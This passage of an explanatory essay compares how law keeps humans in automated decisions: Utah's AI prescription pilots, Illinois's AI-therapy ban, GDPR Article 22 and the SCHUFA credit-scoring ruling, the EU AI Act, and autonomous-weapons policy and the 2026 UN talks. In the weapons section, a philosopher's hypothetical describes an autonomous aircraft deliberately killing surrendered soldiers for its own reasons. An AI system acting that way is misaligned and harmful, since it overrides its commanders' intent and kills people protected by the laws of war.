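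The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), said that doctors were still checking every refill and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It added that the board's role was advisory and that it should have acted in a public meeting instead of by letter. The board corrected this on May 21, when the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

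The protest led the state to bring in outside checks of Doctronic's data, ask for better links to patients' health records, and have the company rewrite its liability terms. A working group from the board now discusses new proposals with the AI office. But the board never got the suspension it wanted, because the legislature had given the power to waive licensing rules to an office in the Department of Commerce, whose head needs the agreement of the relevant regulator but not of the board. The California DMV could similarly end its truck ban without a vote in the legislature.

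Utah can waive only its own laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices at the federal level, could decide that Doctronic's software is a medical device. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission, but that the agency has signaled it does not plan to step in.

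The waivers have spread to harder decisions. A second company, Legion Health, has an agreement for psychiatric refills. In September 2026 Nolla Health launched an AI that issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults who have not seen a doctor about their acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe on its own and a physician will check its prescriptions afterward, daily. The risk from a wrong acne cream is small, but the AI is now making the diagnosis too. The state told the board it had about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

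One long-term model on the state's slides would license AI systems much as the state licenses physicians, with an FDA evaluation, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who has called for common standards of this kind, thinks Utah has already given a medical license to a nonhuman. Under a licensing law that admitted AI, systems would face a test instead of a ban, and those that passed could prescribe without anyone's signature.

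### Illinois bans AI therapy

A doctor can still do the final step of a prescription refill, but therapy mostly has no such step because the conversation is the treatment. A rule that reserved only the final sign-off for a professional would leave a chatbot conducting nearly all of the therapy.

Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025 through the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. No company may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law also bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect a client's emotions or mental state, or communicate with the client as part of the therapy. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it, though a therapist could approve a plan without reviewing it carefully.

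Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, client records and notes, and for finding patterns in anonymized data. They must get the client's written consent before using it this way with recorded or transcribed sessions, and they remain fully responsible for what it produces. A therapist cannot set up a chatbot to talk with clients between appointments, even if the therapist reads every conversation, though ordinary licensing law would probably have allowed some version of that.

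Illinois can fine companies and individuals up to $10,000 per violation. The state relies largely on complaints, and people who like talking to an AI therapist have little reason to file one. The threat also depends on how violations are counted. A company with 5,000 Illinois users could easily absorb a single $10,000 fine, but if each user counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $50 million. It is unclear whether the state has fined anyone yet.

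The law still affected careful companies. Slingshot AI, which makes a therapy app called Ash, blocked new users in Illinois and urged them to write to their legislators. This could be the sudden jump in cost at the legal limit that Cooter described, since a company that wants investors and insurers does not want to operate illegally, whatever the odds of a fine. Another app, Earkick, stayed available but stopped calling its chatbot an "AI counselor" and began calling it a chatbot for self care.

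Earkick's change of wording matters because the law exempts self-help material that is open to the public and does not claim to offer therapy. The law also exempts religious counseling and peer support. Without an exemption for self-help material, the state would have to police self-help books and meditation apps. But the exemption means a company can sometimes comply by describing the same product differently.

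People confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT even though these chatbots do not claim to be therapists. In a national survey led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation in early 2025, before the Illinois law, about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Slingshot complained that the law had removed apps built to give such advice but left general chatbots alone. The company had an obvious interest in making this complaint, but it described the exemption correctly. It is unknown how many former Ash users switched to ChatGPT.

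The law's defenders can reasonably answer that the label itself does harm. A person who believes they are in therapy may put off finding a therapist, or may trust advice they would question from a general chatbot. If that is the main danger, making Earkick drop the word "counselor" was a success even though its software stayed the same.

Other states have passed similar laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. Nevada acted in 2025, shortly before Illinois, and its law also bars companies from representing that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Maine's law dates from 2026, according to *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy,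 leaving out Colorado and Maine and adding Utah. Moen, writing for an app maker, included only laws whose official text could be read, which may explain the omissions.

Utah is on Moen's list but not Ruder's because it did not ban these chatbots. Its 2025 law limits what a mental health chatbot may do with personal information and requires the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI. The state's AI office supported the law partly because clear standards would show companies how they could offer such products.

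### Whose interests licensing serves

Economists have long suspected that licensing, besides protecting clients, protects professionals' incomes by keeping out cheaper competitors. The Utah and Illinois cases offer some support for this.

Doctronic began the process in Utah, basing its case on patients who can't get care. According to its proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. For the psychiatric pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce said that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Doctronic also hopes to make money. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz foresees doctors managing thousands more patients than they do today, and has said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more refills.

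All eleven people who signed the medical board's letter were physicians or physician assistants. One physician and both of the board's public members, who represent people outside the profession, declined to sign. This split may not mean that the signers were protecting their profession's income. The public members voted to ratify the letter a month later, and they may have declined at first for unrelated reasons, such as the way it was written. The signers also asked for a pause to discuss the program, which is a modest request if their goal was to limit competition.

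Doctors mostly find refills a nuisance, because renewing a prescription without seeing the patient takes time and often earns them little or nothing. According to the Stanford summary, physicians let prescriptions expire partly to bring patients in for a checkup, and losing those visits is a risk to preventive care. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, said that patients seen after six months have often changed in ways that matter for their drugs. Doctors are also paid for these visits, and nobody can separate the medical reason from the financial one when both favor the visit. Utah tried to keep the visits by limiting how many refills a patient may get before seeing a clinician. If that limit works, it removes much of the medical objection.

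The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include therapists, backed the state's ban on AI therapy. The law lets therapists use AI to save paperwork but bars AI that might replace them, as a profession guarding its income would want. It also stops any one therapist from using chatbots to take on five times as many clients, so an ambitious therapist would lose money under it. By binding all therapists, the law protects the profession as a whole from both outside companies and members who would automate.

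The charge of self-interest has some merit, but it doesn't settle whether the rules are good, because a self-interested profession can still be right that a chatbot misses things. Patients' alternatives matter more. Someone in Salt Lake City who can't use Doctronic's $4 refill will usually call a doctor's office. In a county with no doctor, the same person may stop taking the drug, and the company's argument is strongest there. A teenager in Illinois with no therapist nearby can still use ChatGPT, and the licensing law does little for them unless the state also trains more therapists.

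## Credit scoring: Europe's rule against solely automated decisions

Licensing laws reserve particular acts, such as prescribing a drug, for trained people. The European Union's rule against solely automated decisions covers decisions about people in any field, from loans to job applications. It began with the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which required every member state to give people a right not to be subject to decisions that rested solely on automated processing and evaluated traits such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. France had passed a similar rule in 1978. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept the rule as Article 22.

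### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that companies must obey Article 22 even if nobody complains.

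A company may still let a machine decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the result. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

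The consent exception makes Article 22 weaker than California's rule for health insurers. A European borrower can agree to let software decide, but Californians can't give up a qualified professional's decision in exchange for a lower premium. The article also places its duties on the company rather than on a responsible individual, and the company can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

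As with Nebraska's sole-basis ban, a lender could escape a literal reading of "solely" by adding a token employee.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how creditworthy consumers are. It predicts whether a person will repay from the past behavior of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she considered incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

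On a literal reading, this was a good defense, since SCHUFA had produced the score and the lender had made the decision. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be a decision prohibited by Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The decision must also seriously affect the person, and on this point the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases." If the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the agency that creates it is making an automated decision, which Article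 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the bank could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

### Why a token employee does not help

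If a rule required only a human signature, a bank could comply by having an employee sign every refusal. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the signature makes no difference if the bank follows the score, because the prohibited decision was already made at the scoring company, where no person judged the applicant. The court considered how often a low score leads to a refusal and did not discuss what any bank employee did. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* likewise concludes that people at the banks did not matter because they followed the scores in almost all credit decisions.

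The ruling partly closes a gap identified by Binns and Veale, who noted that Article 22 covers only the last step of a process. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties, and its concern about missing information arises only when one company calculates the score and another uses it, because a bank that calculates its own scores can explain them. The court's broad reading of "decision" might still cover that bank, or an insurer with in-house software like Cigna's, but the judgment doesn't settle the point.

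### What remains hard to prove

As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use scores, rather than examining this itself, when it decided that a score could count as a decision. Anyone using the ruling against another scoring company has to establish that lenders draw strongly on that company's scores too, which is hard for an applicant who sees only one refusal.

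The refusal rate is also an imperfect test of whether a loan officer actually considered the applications. Suppose two banks each receive applications from 1,000 people with scores below the cutoff, and 20 of them are good risks whom the score has misjudged. A careful officer who finds all 20 refuses 980 applicants, while one who reads nothing refuses all 1,000. The more accurate the score, the smaller this difference becomes. A court that looked only at refusal rates would probably treat the two banks alike, which would give neither a reason to pay for a careful officer. Records of how long officers spent on each file and why they departed from the score would distinguish the two banks, but the banks hold those records.

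In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in the case of a customer whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that she could demand an explanation of how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had actually used her data. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. But the right to an explanation applies only if the decision was automated, so a bank that insists a person decided can dispute that it owes one.

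OQ complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's answer, which did not end the case. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Germany's own provision on credit scores is a valid exception, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation. If Germany passes a provision covering their creation, with the required safeguards, SCHUFA can continue scoring.

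### How regulators judge human involvement

Under guidance that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. An employee who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The British regulator also requires human input to be "meaningful," but Wilson and colleagues complain that academic papers, suppliers and working systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

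A Dutch court applied this kind of test to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained what the reviewers were qualified to judge. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. Uber did not fully comply, and a lower court later set the penalty at €584,000.

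In May 2023, the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated decision. The bank's software had rejected a man's online application for a credit card, although he had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score. When he asked why, the bank told him only in general terms how its scoring worked. The rule on solely automated decisions clearly applied, because no person had taken part. The fine was 1.5% of the €20 million that the GDPR allows even for small companies.

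Both cases began with people who suspected that a machine had made the decision and pursued the matter. Regulators can act without a complaint, because Article 22 applies whether or not anyone invokes it. They could sample a lender's refusals, as a regulator might audit the invented insurance firm, but neither penalty came from such an audit.

### Britain drops the general ban

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 and removed the general ban on solely automated decisions. The change took effect in February 2026. A British lender may now let software make credit decisions on nearly any legal ground that allows it to use the data. The lender must tell applicants that the decision was automated, let them make their case, and give them a human review if they ask. A ban with narrow exceptions still applies to decisions based on sensitive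 data.

The act also puts the regulators' test into statute. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement," and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can add further detail by regulation. But the test matters less than it used to, because a lender that fails it now has to offer safeguards rather than stop.

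Reviewing refusals only on request could save lenders a lot of money. If a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year and a proper review costs £10, reviewing every refusal would cost £100,000. If one applicant in twenty asks for a review, reviewing only those cases would cost £5,000. The British government presented the act as a growth measure and said that the act as a whole would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. Campaigners objected that the new rule leaves it to individuals to find out what happened and challenge it. That objection seems serious, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

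### The EU's proposed change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU digital laws. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), its supporters expect it to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That figure also covers changes to cookie banners and other rules, so it isn't a measure of what Article 22 costs lenders.

The Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the cases in which companies may make them. It also proposed loosening the contract exception. Until now, a bank relying on that exception has had to show that automation was necessary, and regulators could object that a loan officer was able to do the job. Under the proposal, a bank could meet this test even if a person could also make the decision. Lenders could then automate ordinary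 loan decisions, as long as refused applicants could ask for a human. For loans, this would be close to the British rule.

The EDPB, which brings together the national data protection regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, criticized both changes in a joint opinion. They wanted the text to state plainly that such decisions are forbidden unless an exception applies. They accepted that a company should not lose the contract exception merely because a human could theoretically make the decision. But they wanted that point only in the preamble, along with a statement that automation is necessary only if no equally effective and less intrusive method exists, whether automated or not.

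A rule that lets banks automate credit decisions only when no equally effective alternative exists would protect human decisions less as AI improves. If software predicts repayment better than loan officers do, a bank can argue that its officers are not an equally effective alternative. In Froomkin's account of medicine, malpractice law has the same weakness.

The governments of the member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. Their February 2026 draft dropped it, which the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the second draft kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But the preamble would state that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if software is not the only way to make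 it. A preamble does not bind courts as an article does, but they use it to interpret the law. Lenders would therefore get much of what the Commission had offered them, although the article would still read as a ban.

Business groups wanted the GDPR simplified further. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification. The main argument for the Digital Omnibus package is competitiveness. When the Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, the Irish minister Thomas Byrne said that it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation," White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Robin Berjon answers this kind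 of argument by saying that businesses and citizens invest and trade more readily where rules are clear and protections dependable.

Competition between lenders is a weak reason to loosen Article 22, because a lender that obeys it loses little to rivals who face the same rule. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so a British bank can't use Britain's looser rule on customers in Germany. The pressure to loosen the rule falls on legislators who worry about the European economy as a whole, much as California's truck ban mostly put pressure on the state government.

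The European Parliament must agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. According to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament's talks were on hold in early December 2026 because of a split in its largest group, the center-right European People's Party. Article 22 therefore remains in force as the CJEU interpreted it.

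### The AI Act requires someone who can override

The AI Act, by contrast, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but doesn't stop them from deciding. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority, but those staff don't have to decide each case.

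The table shows how the rules apply when a bank refuses a loan because of a low score from an outside agency and an employee signs the refusal letter.

| Rule | What matters | Is the signature enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 22, read literally | Whether a person took part in the refusal | Yes |
| Article 22 after the SCHUFA ruling | Whether the bank draws strongly on the score | No |
| Britain's 2025 act | Whether human involvement was meaningful and, if not, whether the applicant can get a review | No, but the bank may refuse without any person if it offers the safeguards |
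| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether a trained person could override the system | No, unless the signer has that ability and authority |

A bank can comply with either the AI Act or Article 22 of the GDPR without complying with the other. If well-trained staff could override the credit score but almost never do, the bank may comply with the AI Act, but the agency's score is still a decision that Article 22 forbids. If every applicant has validly consented to an automated decision, the bank meets Article 22, but the AI Act still requires it to have people who can override the system.

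The European Commission's draft guidelines use similar reasoning to determine which systems count as high-risk. Bauer reports that adding a person does not take a system out of that class if the person cannot in fact overturn its output. This rules out the simplest use of a token employee, but a regulator still has to find out what the employee can do.

Banks have not yet had to meet the oversight duties, which were due to apply to credit scoring on August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, in a companion to the Digital Omnibus, and the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, moving the date to December 2, 2027. Bauer thinks that until then only contracts can settle whether the human behind an AI system is a real safeguard. But when a loan depends on an outside agency's score, regulators can already test this under the SCHUFA ruling.

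## Weapons: responsible commanders or a treaty ban

When a European bank breaks Article 22, a regulator can fine it. Nobody has similar power over the states that build autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most states answer to an international court only if they have agreed to. A state that keeps people in charge of its weapons while its enemy automates may also lose a war.

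Armies also have practical reasons to automate. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that connect drones to their operators. Losing the link makes a drone useless unless it can finish the attack alone. In October 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

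### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

American policy is to hold commanders responsible. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates either kind must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, according to the department's summary.

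Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. When the department released the 2023 version of the policy, an official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

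Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten square miles for two hours and attack any tank it finds. The commander has judged the area, the time and the type of target, but the software decides which vehicle to hit. The commander has formal authority over the whole attack but actual authority only over the launch. Under the directive, this can be an appropriate level of judgment.

The phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations, and the 2023 revision left it unchanged, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for not clarifying it. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a missile interceptor has to act faster than a person can. But a standard loose enough to fit every weapon gives reviewers little reason to reject any.

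The directive is also easy to change because it is department policy, not a statute. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted that it doesn't bind other agencies, including the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered faster adoption of AI and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Commanders at every level remain personally accountable for meeting the memorandum's requirements, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026).

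Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update might cut testing short or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego (2026)). If it did, commanders would answer for weapons they had less chance to understand, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Can anyone fairly be blamed?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons, because nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the weapons did. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have already surrendered. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners, and not because of a malfunction.

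Sparrow argues that no one can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that chooses its targets with enough independence. The programmers could not predict what a machine that learns would decide, and they may have warned the army about this. Commanders who order a launch accept the risk that an artillery shell will land in the wrong place. But the more freely a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the order determines what happens, and at some point Sparrow thinks that blaming the commander becomes unfair. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but cannot bear the blame themselves. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how war may be fought, requires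 that someone can answer for the deaths.

The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for choosing to use the weapon, just as an officer who fires an unguided rocket at a town is responsible for where it lands, even if wind affects its path. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems from a UN group of government experts (GGE on LAWS), likewise states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines."

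This reply is convincing when the commander can foresee roughly what the weapon will do. A commander who knows that a drone sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks, and launches it over farmland anyway, has risked other people's lives and can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow's aircraft is different because its choice would surprise the commander. The two positions could be combined in a rule that forbids weapons whose behavior commanders can't predict and holds commanders responsible for the rest. The experts' draft does both on paper, since it also prohibits using weapons whose effects commanders can't anticipate and limit.

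The larger difficulty is that the law seldom punishes commanders for mistakes. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. Superiors can be guilty of crimes that they should have known their subordinates were committing, but this rule doesn't cover machines, which cannot commit crimes. If a commander relied on good test reports and the drone then destroyed a bus full of civilians, the commander would probably not be guilty of a crime.

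Human errors in war also go largely unpunished. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but filed no criminal charges because, it said, nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Kunduz weakens Sparrow's argument against machines in particular, since the same gap in accountability exists without them. But it also gives little reason to think that fear of punishment will make commanders examine what an autonomous weapon does.

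### Why victims can't sue

In other fields, a victim who can't get anyone prosecuted may still claim damages. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Some of the victims' families sued the US government and the companies that had built Aegis, the ship's computerized air defense system.

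A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The US government can be sued only where it consents, and the statute that gives its consent excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. The court also rejected the claims against the manufacturers, because it saw no duty of care toward people the military attacks in combat, even by mistake. So the usual alternative of moving liability from the user to the developer does not work here either. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 per victim, without accepting legal liability.

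Victims do no better in their own courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting its courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. Suing the officer does not help either, because American law makes the government the defendant when an employee was acting within the job. In any case, an officer could not pay the damages for a destroyed village. If autonomous weapons turned a border incident into a war, the harm could exceed what the state itself could pay.

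The hypothetical insurance firm kept its employee only if errors cost it enough in damages. An army can expect to pay almost no damages, so civil liability gives it almost no reason to keep a person in the decision.

### What a treaty would forbid

Most supporters of prohibition want to ban only some autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, favors a two-tier treaty, described in its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The treaty would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. For the others, it would limit the kinds of targets, the area and duration of an attack, the situations in which armies use them, and the scale of that use.

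Only the ban on targeting people would act as a ban on delegation. It would apply even to a weapon that distinguished soldiers from civilians better than a soldier can. The ICRC supports it partly for practical reasons. A weapon programmed to attack soldiers must also recognize when one is wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

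Since 2024 a group of government experts had been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the July 2026 draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but complained that it lacked any ban on targeting people. The experts had also removed a clause limiting the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. An ordinary bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but a machine might still attack it after it has returned to carrying civilians.

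| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft, July 2026 | ICRC proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that searches a set area for tanks | Allowed, usually after senior review | Allowed with human judgment and control | Allowed with limits on area, time and scale |
| Drone that searches a set area for soldiers | Allowed, usually after senior review | Allowed if it can comply with the laws of war | Forbidden |
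| Weapon whose effects its users can't anticipate | Should fail the required tests | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Without the ICRC's additions, the draft is closer to the American approach than to a ban. It mainly forbids what the laws of war already forbid and requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. Turkey told the final meeting that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript.

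The experts also had to decide which weapons count as autonomous. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for. A system given a category of targets to search for can still count as autonomous, but a drone sent against a particular enemy formation that the attackers have identified themselves apparently would not.

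These rules would do little about rubber-stamping. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently. Even if the officers' account is right, Lavender falls outside a treaty on weapons that attack without human intervention, because a person approved each strike, just as Cigna's doctors signed every refusal.

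### How the 2026 talks ended

In September 2026 the experts adopted their report by consensus. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting that prepared the November conference, Austria's delegate complained that a few states had forced deletions and fundamental changes to the report at the last minute. Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own form of it. Its delegate said autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

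The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Fewer were ready to start negotiating, but the number was growing. In September 2025, a group of 42 states said they were ready (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of which had a vote in the CCW.

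The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. According to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations all week at the November conference in Geneva and kept out observers, including the European Union, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Countries that wanted a treaty, among them Austria, Brazil and Ireland, softened their demands in the final hours for fear of getting nothing.

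The conference ended on November 21 with members agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument and have experts report back in 2028. They left open whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws found it disappointing but said it "could have been much worse," according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

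The outcome is a little better than in 2021 because there is now an agreed text to work from. The previous review conference agreed only to ten more days of discussion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. But the states that would have to give up the most are refusing a binding rule, and they will still have a veto in 2028.

Some observers and former officers therefore want supporters to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. That would avoid the veto but leave out the countries with the most advanced weapons, as happened with landmines.

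### One ban that held and one that weakened

In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and no army is known to have used such a weapon widely in battle since. The ICRC cites this ban as proof that states can outlaw a weapon before it spreads.

Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies may still dazzle people temporarily, guide bombs with lasers and aim lasers at an enemy's optical equipment, even if this accidentally blinds someone. They also already had rifles for stopping enemy soldiers. The treaty probably helped by making blinding lasers disreputable before armies came to rely on them, but nobody can say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty and how much to the weapon's limited usefulness.

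Landmines were already in wide use when governments tried to ban them. After the CCW failed to ban antipersonnel mines in 1996, a group of governments led by Canada negotiated a full ban outside it and signed the treaty in Ottawa in 1997. More than 160 states joined, and they destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States did not join.

The mine ban treaty held for most members as long as they did not expect to fight a neighbor that used mines. Russia then used them extensively in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia kept. Ukraine cannot leave until its war ends, because the treaty delays the withdrawal of a member at war. It announced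 in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. The ICRC's 2026 paper still lists the mine ban among the successes. That is fair for most members, but those that faced an armed rival outside the treaty have left or are trying to.

Autonomous weapons resemble mines more than blinding lasers because they are already in use and valuable to the side that has them, and the states most able to build them oppose a binding rule. A ban on them would be harder to verify than a ban on mines. An inspector can identify a mine by looking at it, but the same drone may attack with or without an operator's approval depending on its software. Some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of military doctrine and policy, according to Just Security. California could enforce its truck ban at weigh stations, but a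 country can't check the settings of its rival's drones, so a government that suspected cheating would have a reason to break the ban first.

Basing the definition on capability, as the experts did, helps a little because it would cover a drone even when its autonomous mode was switched off. But it would also cover many weapons that armies already own, which gives them another reason to oppose strict rules.

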